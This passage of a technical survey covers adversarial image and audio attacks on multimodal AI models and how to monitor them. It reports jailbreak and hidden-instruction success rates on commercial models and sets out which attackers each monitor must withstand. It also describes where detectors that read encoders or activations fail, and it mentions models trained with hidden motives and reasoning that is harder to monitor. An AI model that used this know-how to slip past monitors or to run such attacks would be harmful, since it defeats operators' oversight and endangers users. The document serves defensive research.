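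On the science questions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5 and 79% on Gemini 2.5, but only 2% on Claude 4.5. On captions, where success was judged against the target sentence, the rates were 74%, 53%, 81% and 7%, in the same order.

The caption figures look stronger than they are. Ding and colleagues describe this standard as requiring the exact sentence, but they counted any answer whose similarity score exceeded 0.3. On GPT-4o, the average score over all attempts was 0.34. With 74% of attempts counted as successes, the successful ones cannot have averaged more than

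$$0.339/0.74\approx 0.46,$$

on a scale where 1 is a full match. Many of those captions probably mentioned the planted message without delivering it as intended. The same calculation for the science questions gives 0.82/0.82 = 1, so there the model really did give the answer the attackers wanted.

Removing the lettering cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o captions from 74% to 54%, by the same loose standard. A very good text recogniser might therefore catch some of these images, but the perturbation alone still worked more than half the time.

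### Jailbreaks on closed models

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) pursued the same goal as Schaeffer and colleagues and had more success. They computed a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and constrained it in roughly the way Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. They required the image to keep working when moved, turned or resized, and they discouraged fine noise. The resulting image contained letter-like shapes and was not designed to look like an ordinary photograph.

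The team tested it on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models complied with 32% of harmful requests on average, compared with 20% without the attack. The test did not include the most harmful requests.

Part of that 12-point rise may come from the fixed wording the attack puts around each request, rather than from the image. On four open models, compliance with one set of harmful requests was about 6% with no attack, roughly 25% with the wording alone, and 58% with the wording and image together. Cui and colleagues' main results don't include a figure for the wording alone on the commercial models. A text-only monitor could look for the wording, though an attacker can change it.

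Their experiments also help explain the earlier failure. When they removed the constraints on the image, average compliance on the same four models was 30%, little more than the wording alone achieved. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding for unconstrained images. Since the constraints made the difference, the 2024 result describes the attacks available then and does not show that models will stay protected.

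*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher rates, 52% and 69%, on two commercial systems, one of them Gemini. An automatic judge produced these rates, and the paper warns against treating its judgements as equal to human ones. The attack also rewords the request, so the rates do not measure the effect of the perturbation alone.

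An operator cannot rely on one jailbreak to test every model. *PHANTOM* (2026) compared several kinds of image-based jailbreak on nine open and six closed models. MML was the most widely effective, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 largely resisted it. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to another attack, CSDJ, which was less effective against the open models. A detector builder who tested Opus 4.8 only with MML would have thought the model nearly safe.

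### Why the results mostly agree

The studies set different goals and counted success differently.

| Study | What the image had to achieve | Largest change per value | What counted as success | Result on models not used to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Compliance with many harmful requests | No limit | High score for harmful, useful answers | Almost none, except on near-copies |
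| Cui and colleagues | Compliance with many harmful requests | No small limit | A judge finds that the answer meets the request | 32%, against 20% with no attack, on three small commercial models |
| Nie and colleagues | A description of a different picture | 16/255 or 8/255 | Similarity above 0.5 | 77% on ten commercial models at 16/255; 48% on six at 8/255 |
| Ding and colleagues | A chosen sentence | 16/255 | Similarity above 0.3 | 53–82% on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5; 2–7% on Claude 4.5 |

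The attacker's goal explains the gap between jailbreaks and wrong descriptions better than the size of the change does. Size cannot explain it, because Schaeffer and colleagues allowed any change and failed, while Nie and colleagues succeeded with a small one. To get a wrong description, the attacker only has to make the encoder's output resemble that of another picture, and the language model then correctly describes what it receives. For a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to override the language model's training, even for requests the attacker has not written yet.

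There is also some evidence that encoders make similar mistakes. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned pictures through several models and compared the vectors with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X_i$ and $X_j$ hold two networks' vectors for the same pictures, one picture to a row and with the average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_i,X_j)=\frac{\|X_j^{\top}X_i\|_F^2}{\|X_i^{\top}X_i\|_F\;\|X_j^{\top}X_j\|_F},$$

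where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the two networks arrange the pictures identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Nie and colleagues found strong similarity between the later layers of a public CLIP encoder and those of InternVL-3.5, a model they later attacked. Pushing a pizza towards the elephants in one network is then likely to push it the same way in the other. The route from the encoder into the language model is less uniform, as the failed transfer to the two-stage model suggests.

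Steering an answer while leaving the picture recognisable falls between these goals. Zhang and colleagues' images, for instance, hardly changed the tone of GPT-4o's answers. The evidence on making a model produce a sentence the attacker chose is more mixed. M-Attack, a 2025 method, produced a wrong description on Claude 4.6 in 43% of Nie and colleagues' tests, but a chosen sentence on Claude 4.5 in at most 6% of Ding and colleagues' tests. On Gemini, it did worse with descriptions (38% on version 3.1) than with captions (at least 65% on version 2.5). Because the versions and thresholds differ, these comparisons can't establish how much harder it is to produce a chosen sentence, but they do show that results on one company's model are a poor guide to results on another's.

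All these figures are for images. Chen and colleagues also tried their altered audio on commercial voice agents, so transfer to closed models is a concern for audio too.

### Open parts inside closed products

A product with a closed interface can still contain parts that anyone can download. For example, a company might fine-tune an open vision-language model on its own documents and sell access to the result. Its customers never see the new weights, but the encoder may be identical to the public one, since developers often leave it unchanged when they adapt such a model. An attacker may learn which open model the company used from the product's documentation or licence notices.

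Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured what an attacker can do with the encoder alone. They computed attacks on four open models without using the language model, then asked each full model for a one-sentence description. They limited the change to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 of the full pixel range, or about 13, 26 and 51 steps out of 255. The largest of these changes would usually be visible.

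When any wrong description counted as success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest limit. An operator worried about a model overlooking what is in a picture should therefore assume that an attacker needs to know only the encoder. Forcing a model to give the description of a particular, randomly chosen picture was much harder, and the success rate depended heavily on the model. It was 41% to 47% on IBM's Granite-Vision, 26% to 30% on Apple's FastVLM, 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

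This attack takes no more compute when the language model is bigger. Zini and colleagues tested it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, where the encoder accounts for 18% of the parameters. The 72-billion-parameter version uses the same encoder, which accounts for 0.9% of its parameters. They did not test the larger version, so the attack's success rate on it is unknown.

An attacker who knows only which encoder a product uses can more easily make the product misdescribe an image than make it break its rules, since Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks failed to transfer between models with the same encoder. A product that runs a lightly retrained copy of a whole public model is more vulnerable. It resembles the near-copies in those experiments, and if several other versions of the model are public, an attacker can compute one image against all of them. The operator of such a product should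 plan as though the attacker had the weights.

Small organisations may be more exposed because they use small open models with few safeguards. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes tests at Florida International University in which altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The tests used BLIP-2, an open research model, not any business's own system.

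### What laboratories measure

Laboratories report safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. Several 2026 cards include prompt injection results, usually grouped by the model's task. One card from Anthropic has separate sections for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, but its contents page lists no injection test specifically for images.

The results on computer use come closest, because an agent that operates a graphical interface typically takes screenshots as input. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in such an interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

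These figures also show why a threat description should state the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached

$$1-(1-0.178)^{8}\approx 79\%$$

by the eighth attempt. They needed 200, so some scenarios probably gave way at once while others held out for a long time. The published figures do not separate instructions written on the screen from instructions carried by altered pixels, so an operator can't use them to estimate resistance to perturbations.

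Other laboratories published less. When VentureBeat compared companies' documents after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single injection score, for connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. OpenAI later published more results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

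Anthropic's newer models also improved on these tests. According to The Decoder, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with a product safeguard switched on. On a general injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Some measurements of prompt injection are encouraging, but none of the figures above separately measures injection through images, let alone through perturbed ones. This matters because, as Nie and colleagues' results on Claude Opus 4.8 show, a model can do fairly well on injection tests and still pass a violent picture as safe. An operator who relies on a vendor's score should ask whether the test included optimised perturbations, how large they were and which models the testers used to make them.

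### Use outside research

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented attack appears to have used an optimised image or sound perturbation against a deployed multimodal model outside research or security testing. The attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini described here were experiments, and so was the image in a code repository that DeepKeep reported.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An altered chart that makes an answer more optimistic leaves no obvious trace, and an operator who logs only text has nothing to examine later. Another likely reason for the lack of reports is that attackers have easier options. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote instructions into photographs in colours close to the background, which takes no knowledge of the model's weights. At best, 64% of attempts made GPT-4-turbo output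 the attacker's text. The model received only the image, without a user's question to answer as well, so real injections may succeed less often. Even so, a criminal would probably try this before computing a perturbation, and an operator with a small budget should deal with faint lettering first.

### Attackers and what each one demands of a monitor

The strength of the evidence in this table refers to experiments, since there are no field data.

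| Attacker | Evidence | What the monitor must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| A user who has the full weights | Strong. Every open model that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked gave way | Images with no size limit, any number of attempts, and harmful requests of every kind |
| A third party who has the full weights | Strong. Bailey and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues steered answers to questions they had not used in the search | Normal-looking images beside innocent questions, with answers that may break no rule |
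| Someone who has near-copies of the model | Strong with eight near-copies, partial with one, in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests | The same as for an attacker with the full weights |
| Someone who has only the encoder | Strong for any wrong description; from 2% to 47% for a chosen one, in Zini and colleagues' tests | Images that the model misdescribes fluently and without any sign of trouble |
| Someone who has only other public models and wants a wrong description | Strong. Nie and colleagues averaged 77% on ten commercial models | Changes of up to at least 16/255, made on encoders the operator cannot predict, that may also fool a second model used as a checker |
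| The same person, seeking a chosen sentence | Mixed. Ding and colleagues had high rates on GPT and Gemini and low ones on Claude | Perturbations combined with faint lettering, tested on the exact model in use |
| The same person, seeking a universal jailbreak | Limited but growing. Cui and colleagues raised compliance from 20% to 32% on small commercial models | Conspicuous images that still work after resizing, paired with reworded requests |
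| Someone who has only the product | Moderate. Nagaraja and colleagues reached 64% on an older model | Writing too faint for people to notice |

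## Choosing the point in the model at which to monitor

Once an operator knows which attackers to expect, the next choice is where the monitor should look. Between the uploaded file and the answer, a model built like LLaVA produces three further versions of the image. If $x$ is the pixels or waveform and $q$ the vectors for the user's question, then

$$v=E(x),\qquad p=P(v),\qquad h^{(\ell)}=f_\ell(p,q),$$

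where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f_\ell$ the first $\ell$ layers of the language model. The activations $h^{(\ell)}$ are the hidden states. A monitor can read $x$, $v$, $p$ or $h^{(\ell)}$.

Each step uses only the previous step's output, except the last, which also uses the question. If a perturbation left $v$ unchanged, the answer would be unchanged too, so every successful attack changes the image's representation at all four points. The change may still be undetectable at some of them, because the monitor has to recognise an abnormal reading without the clean version for comparison.

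| Reading point | What a successful attack leaves there | What the monitor needs | What the reading leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | The perturbation itself, which may be a few steps out of 255 per value | Only the file | Whether the model is sensitive to the change |
| Encoder output | Vectors that differ enough to move the answer | The encoder's weights or access to the running model, which computes these vectors anyway | The question, and what the language model will do with the vectors |
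| Projected tokens | The same difference, in the language model's input space | The encoder and the projector | The same as for the encoder output |
| Hidden states | A change in the activations from which the model writes its answer | The full weights and at least a partial run of the language model | Whether an altered image or an honest input caused the state, and anything that happens later in the answer |

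The raw image or audio contains every change the attacker made, mixed with camera noise, compression and other changes that don't affect the model's answer. A company that buys access to a closed model can still check this raw input, since the company has the file.

The encoder's output doesn't depend on the user's question, so an operator can score an image once, when it arrives, and reuse the score for every later question. However, the same score then applies to all those questions, including ones to which the attack is irrelevant. Running a separate copy of the encoder takes little compute compared with running a large language model.

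Projecting the image vectors puts them in the same space as the vectors for words, so a monitor can compare the two. Projection makes the vectors longer but cannot add information about the image.

Hidden states can combine the image with the question, but only at the text positions after the image. LLaVA's language model works from left to right and the image tokens come first, so the activations at the 576 image positions are identical for every question. Averaging over those positions in a deep layer therefore requires running the language model but captures no information about what the user asked. Reading the last token of the input, as Du and colleagues did for their perplexity baseline, avoids this problem.

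### Turning image tokens into words

If image tokens share a space with words, a monitor might translate them and pass the result to an ordinary text filter. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, introduced a simple translation method called EmbedLens. It compares a vector $h$ with every row $e_i$ of the language model's table of word vectors and returns the closest:

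$$\mathrm{EmbedLens}(h)=\operatorname{TopK}_i\left(\frac{h^{\top}e_i}{\|h\|_2\,\|e_i\|_2}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TopK keeps the $k$ words with the highest values.

Fan and colleagues found the words nearest to image tokens in photographs whose objects people had labelled. Only about 2% of the tokens that fell on a labelled object had the correct label among their nearest words at the input to the language model. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer.

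They also found that only about 60% of image tokens carry information specific to the picture. The rest are nearly the same for every image, and their nearest words are fragments such as "igh" and "jav". A large group of these, about 30% of all tokens, was useless or slightly harmful to LLaVA-1.5. Removing this group raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Ordinary photographs therefore produce hundreds of meaningless readouts, so a monitor cannot treat a meaningless readout as a warning.

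Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that a table of single words is the wrong thing to compare with. A row of the table represents a word before the model has read the sentence around it. LatentLens instead uses the vectors that a language model computes for words in context. The team ran 2.99 million captions of photographs through each language model and stored word vectors from eight layers. For a new vector, the method returns the closest stored ones:

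$$\mathrm{LatentLens}(h)=\operatorname{TopK}_{j,t,m}\;\cos\big(h,\;r^{(m)}_{j,t}\big),$$

where $r^{(m)}_{j,t}$ is the vector at layer $m$ for word $t$ of caption $j$. The result comes with its sentence. For a patch of a clock tower, the method returned the word "clocks" from a caption about a stone tower.

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the image patch, was related to it or described something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens produced at least one such word for 68% of image tokens. Comparison with the word table, the method EmbedLens uses, did so for 32%. LogitLens, an older method that uses the table from which the model picks its output words, did so for 24%. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples.

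The 32% is consistent with Fan and colleagues' 2% because they counted only an exact label on the object itself, while the 32% includes any related word, as judged by GPT-5.

Krojer et al. and Fan et al. both found that image tokens enter the language model already resembling its middle-layer representations of text. In Krojer et al.'s tests, the stored text vectors closest to an image token usually came from around layers 8 to 16, even before any layer had processed the token. When Fan et al. retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that image tokens skipped the first few layers, its average score hardly changed. Reading image positions in those early layers will probably give a monitor little more information than reading the projected tokens.

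Computation is not a major obstacle to using LatentLens as a monitor. Building the store of vectors took about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model, and searching it took 29 milliseconds per image. Keeping 1% of the vectors lowered the share of readable tokens only from 72% to 67% in the three models tested.

Its errors on clean images are a bigger problem. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the method gave a fitting word for 55% to 62% of tokens. At that rate, one clean image in LLaVA-1.5 would yield some 220 to 260 tokens whose words do not fit the picture. On two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only about a third of tokens had a fitting word. A nearest-neighbour search also always returns the closest stored match, even if it is a poor one. Because the stored captions describe scenes, a token that steers the model towards an advertisement would be matched to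 a scene word. An operator looking for injected instructions would have to add instructions to the store.

The main experiments in both papers use unaltered images, so they don't show how either readout behaves on an adversarial one. Krojer and colleagues also say they have not studied whether the recovered words affect what the model goes on to do. The most promising result for a monitor is that, on pictures of writing, LatentLens returned the words in the image, while LogitLens tended to return words likely to come next, such as "potato" after "couch". This suggests that LatentLens might recover lettering that a model can read but a text recognition scanner cannot, though that also needs testing.

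### An image that replaces a written instruction

Some attacks should be unusually easy to translate into words. To jailbreak models, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, made images and sounds that take the place of a typed request. The attack needs the encoder, the projector and the table of word vectors, but not the rest of the language model. It starts from random noise and changes the input until some of the projected vectors lie near those of the written request. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried something similar in 2023 and failed, but Geng and colleagues got close enough for the models to follow the request.

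An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that at least one of five answers gave the harmful content. LLaVA-1.5-13B complied with 3% of typed requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. When an image carried the request and the text prompt was empty, the rate was 74%. Adding text that framed the task without naming it raised the rate to 81%. For Qwen-Audio, an audio-language model, the three figures were 1%, 61% and 76%. A monitor that read only the text prompt would have had no input in the condition with no typed text.

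EmbedLens measures closeness to the same word vectors that the attack aims for, so the words of the request might appear in its readout. A rough calculation shows how close a token would have to be. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. LLaVA-1.5-13B uses 5,120 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000, so the best match that chance would produce is about

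$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5120}}\times\sqrt{2\ln 32000}\approx 0.064.$$

If word vectors pointed in random directions, an image token with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the intended word would usually be closer to that word than to any other. Real word vectors cluster, so the token would need a higher similarity, and the closest word might be a related one instead. A related word could be nearly as informative to a monitor.

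Geng and colleagues' main experiments include no such readout, so this remains an inference. Their search stopped before the vectors matched exactly, and an inexact match does not always convey the request's meaning. With no typed text, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recognised the request in 92% of cases, but the 7-billion-parameter version did so in 43%. The request also occupies only twelve words' worth of vectors, about 2% of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, so a monitor that averaged over the whole image could easily miss it. The monitor would have to examine tokens one at a time and look for several that together read as a request.

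A monitor that reads a model's hidden states can still be less accurate on images than on text. Geng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe typed requests using LLaVA-1.5-13B's hidden state at the last input token. At the best of the four layers they tried, it was 87% accurate on typed requests and 72% accurate on requests carried by images. Accuracy also fell at the other three layers. The likely reason is that unsafe requests in image form produce different activations from the typed ones used in training. The team's plot shows these activations scattered across the safe and unsafe groups. Operators should therefore test a text-trained hidden-state monitor on images before using it to monitor them.

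### A soft prompt with no matching words

A soft prompt can steer a model even when its vectors aren't close to any useful word. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gives a harmless example from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. They inserted one to three vectors between the image tokens and the text tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B, and tuned them on ten labelled images at a time to help the model find objects in unfamiliar kinds of images, such as aerial photographs. Across 20 datasets, the average detection score rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100.

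Each vector began as the vector for a single space character. After training, its nearest words were still close to that starting point, so a readout like EmbedLens would have shown little more than a space. When the researchers asked the model what the vectors meant, it usually treated them as a space too.

The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement, so these neighbours had some function, even if a person could not have guessed it by reading them. In a separate test, when the researchers left the object's name out of the question, the trained vectors lay closest to image patches showing the object. A readout that searched image patches as well as words would have found a meaning that the words alone did not show.

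The researchers also tried to put the vectors' effect into words. They had the model describe the target objects while the soft prompt was active, condensed the descriptions into a written instruction and used that instead. It scored 12.5. An instruction made in the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2, and the soft prompt itself, in its best position for each dataset, scored 14.7. By this measure the written version captured

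$$\frac{12.5-12.2}{14.7-12.2}\approx 12\%$$

of what the soft prompt added. Repeated runs varied by 20% to 28%, so even that small share could be chance.

These vectors could take any value, whereas an attacker who alters an image is limited to what the encoder and projector can produce. Zhang and colleagues' images are closer to the real threat. Some of them made LLaVA answer in Spanish far more often than a written instruction did, so the effect of their image tokens was not equivalent to that instruction. This suggests that there may be no words that match what those tokens encode, and a word readout might therefore show only the photograph's ordinary contents. A detector that checks whether the encoder's vectors are abnormal, without translating them into words, does not depend on a matching word.

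### Training the encoder and language model together

LLaVA-1.5 uses the public CLIP image encoder unchanged, so anyone can download it and reproduce its vectors. Other developers train the encoder together with the language model that decodes its output. This training rewards only the final answers, so the encoder can represent its input in any way that lets the language model produce good answers.

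A little algebra shows how private that code can become. Suppose the projector begins by multiplying the encoder's vector $v$ by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(WA^{-1})(Av)=Wv.$$

A second model whose encoder outputs $Av$ and whose projector begins with $WA^{-1}$ would therefore give the same answers as the first to every input. Its encoder vectors could look entirely different, and a detector fitted to the first model would then fail on it. Joint training permits such differences, but we can't infer from this how far real models drift.

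None of the few relevant measurements tests a detector directly. Nie and colleagues found a public CLIP encoder and InternVL-3.5 to be similar, but their measure ignores rotations, so even a perfect score would not mean that a detector could move from one model to the other without refitting. Krojer and colleagues trained nine models in which only the projector could change, and 60% to 85% of the image tokens were readable with LatentLens at almost every layer. In six ready-made models, whose developers had trained more than the projector, the average share of readable tokens ranged from 33% to 86%. Molmo-7B-D, one of these six, had the highest average, so further training does not by itself make image tokens unreadable.

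*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* provides the closest evidence on updates. Moving its tuned vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B raised the new model's score by 0.8 points from 9.9, which closes about 17% of the gap to the 14.7 reached with the vectors on the older model. The vectors helped on 13 datasets and hurt on 7. Part of what they encoded was evidently specific to the older model, although they were vectors at the language model's input, not an encoder's output.

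Some companies use a closed model and run a public encoder beside it as a reference. By inference, the reference may miss an attack computed with the closed model's own weights, because a change that affects one encoder may not affect another. Such changes can be specific to particular models. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images worked on the models they were made for and on almost no others. The reference should be more likely to catch attacks by people who lack the closed model's weights. Nie and colleagues, for example, computed their images on public CLIP encoders, so the images must have changed the vectors those encoders produce.

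A detector may also need refitting whenever the developer updates the model. A monitor that reads the encoder's output before the projector should still work after an update that doesn't change the encoder, but one that reads projected tokens or hidden states may not. Operators can check by running a fixed set of clean and altered images through the old and new versions and comparing the detector's scores. They should also check that the altered images still steer the new version, because an attack may stop working after an update.

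### Models without a separate encoder

Some models have no separate encoder whose output a monitor could read. Adept's Fuyu-8B, released in 2023, cuts an image into patches and passes each one through a single matrix into the language model. Each image token is a weighted combination of one patch's pixel values, so reading it is little different from reading the pixels. Fuyu-8B combines information from different patches only inside the language model, so a monitor that needs processed features has to read hidden states. Because no clear boundary separates the layers that process the image from those that work out the answer, the operator has to find a useful layer by experiment.

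Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, turns each image into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, and one network processes those codes together with text. A perturbation affects this network only if it changes at least one code, and a monitor can read the codes exactly. But each code stands for a visual detail rather than a word, and ordinary pictures use the same codes, so a monitor could detect an attack only from an unusual combination of them. In a mixed design such as HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, which takes in both codes and continuous vectors for sound, a monitor that reads only the codes would miss an attack that arrives through the vectors.

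These points follow from the designs, not from tests of monitors. Krojer and colleagues suggest that LatentLens could be applied in future to models trained on several kinds of input from the start.

### Translating hidden states into text

Newer tools generate a description of an activation instead of looking up its nearest words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $a$ into text, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

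$$a\;\longrightarrow\;t=V(a)\;\longrightarrow\;\hat a=R(t).$$

Training rewards descriptions from which the rebuilt $\hat a$ comes close to $a$. The method can therefore write sentences that no stored library contains.

In one test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions and in fewer than 3% without them. The tool also helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Training data caused that problem, but Zhang and colleagues' attacks produce the same symptom.

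The descriptions can be wrong, and some mention details that appear nowhere in the input. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods before trusting them. Each activation also takes hundreds of words or word fragments to describe. At 200 tokens apiece, describing every image token in LLaVA-1.5 at a single layer would take

$$576\times200\approx115{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

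for one picture. A monitor could describe only the last input token, at the risk of missing what the others contain. Anthropic's announcement describes training on text and gives no results for images. For a soft prompt with no equivalent in words, a poor reconstruction might itself be a warning sign, but this is conjecture.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, takes much less compute. It applies one fixed matrix at each layer to read out the concepts the model is using. In their evaluations, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

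Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic wants monitors that read activations. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

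Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey's concern is a model's own unwanted behaviour, so an operator worried about altered images would still have to test any such monitor on them.

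## Detecting altered images from the vision encoder's output

If a detector that reads a vision encoder's vectors doesn't have the clean version of an image, it needs something else to compare the image with. Some detectors use modified copies of the image, while others use known attacks or ordinary pictures. JailGuard and VLMGuard, also described below, read other parts of the model, but researchers use them as baselines for the detectors that read encoder vectors.

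### Comparing an image with modified copies of itself

An attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values. Compressing the picture or flipping it left to right should therefore disturb the perturbation more than the picture itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on their own attack, in which a hidden instruction steers the model's answers while the picture stays recognisable. For an image $x$, an encoder $E$ and modifications $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score is

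$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(E(x),\,E(a_i(x))\big).$$

A low score means that small changes to the image move its vectors a long way, which is a reason to suspect that the image is adversarial. The team used six modifications: JPEG compression, blur, small shifts and rotations, colour changes, a mirror flip and a change of perspective.

On MiniGPT-4, clean images had an average similarity of 0.860 to their modified copies, and perturbed images had an average of 0.605. On InstructBLIP the averages were 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA they were 0.452 and 0.396, with standard deviations of 0.174 and 0.153, so the two groups largely overlapped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test may work for some models but not for LLaVA.

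The choice of modification matters as much as the choice of model. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ for clean and perturbed images and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to the published means and standard deviations for two of the modifications. The AUROCs are estimates, since Zhang and colleagues did not publish any for this test.

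| Modification | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG: clean / perturbed similarity | 0.880 / 0.555 | 0.417 / 0.390 | 0.494 / 0.285 |
| JPEG: estimated AUROC | 0.99 | 0.55 | above 0.99 |
| Blur: clean / perturbed similarity | 0.621 / 0.549 | 0.525 / 0.374 | 0.586 / 0.277 |
| Blur: estimated AUROC | 0.67 | 0.78 | above 0.99 |

By this estimate, blur is the least useful of the six modifications on MiniGPT-4 and the most useful on LLaVA. Colour changes gave the reverse of the expected result on LLaVA, where perturbed images were more similar to their recoloured copies than clean images were to theirs (0.407 against 0.337). Averaging all six may make detection worse than using one good modification alone, so an operator has to test each modification on the encoder in use.

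LLaVA's encoder seems to react strongly to harmless changes, which makes clean images look unstable too. The MiniGPT-4 result is also somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Zhang and colleagues give the average similarity between clean images and copies modified in the same six ways as 0.685, not 0.860. Different settings might explain the difference, but if 0.685 is nearer the truth, the gap between clean and perturbed images on MiniGPT-4 is much smaller than it looks.

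### Comparing answers instead of vectors

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the model's answers. It makes up to eight modified copies of an input, has the model respond to each and flags the input if the responses differ by more than a set amount. Although it uses only the text of the responses, comparing them shows how the answer changes when the pixels do, which a monitor of a single conversation can't detect. Each check requires running the whole model several times.

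JailGuard classified 82.9% of image inputs correctly in its developers' tests, which used attacks that had succeeded on MiniGPT-4. Reducing the number of copies from eight to four lowered accuracy only slightly. The developers chose the modifications using examples of known attacks, and they warn that the detector may fail on unseen attacks.

JailGuard was much worse at detecting hidden instructions than jailbreaks. In tests by Du and colleagues, its AUROC for hidden instructions was 0.67 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.72 on Phi-3-Vision, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for jailbreaks. A likely reason is that disrupting a jailbreak changes the answer a lot, from harmful content to a refusal, whereas disrupting a hidden instruction may change only the tone slightly, for example by making the answer less positive about a share price.

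### Redrawing the image from its caption

MirrorCheck also compares two images, but it makes the second one from words. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, have the model caption the image, pass the caption to an image generator and compare the result with the original. If $F$ is the captioning model, $G$ the generator and $I$ a separate image encoder, the score is

$$S(x)=\cos\Big(I(x),\;I\big(G(F(x))\big)\Big).$$

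If a perturbation makes the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator produces an image of a bus and the similarity drops. A second version of MirrorCheck picks the generator and several encoders at random for each image, so an attacker cannot prepare for a particular combination.

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The randomised version classified up to 99% of images correctly on BLIP-2, 85% on LLaVA and 67% on MiniGPT-4. In their results, JailGuard scored 85% on MiniGPT-4 and matched MirrorCheck on LLaVA, although they describe MirrorCheck as consistently better than other methods. The full procedure takes about 15 seconds per image. Using fewer steps to generate the picture cuts this to 1.2 seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

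MirrorCheck depends on the attack changing the caption, but a hidden instruction is designed to leave the description intact. When Du and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on such attacks, its AUROC was 0.72 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.73 on Phi-3. On LLaVA-1.6, it did best when the instruction changed the language of the answer (0.78) and worst when it added an advertisement (0.63). This may be because the image generator handles French or Spanish captions poorly, whereas a caption with an advertisement at the end still describes the image accurately.

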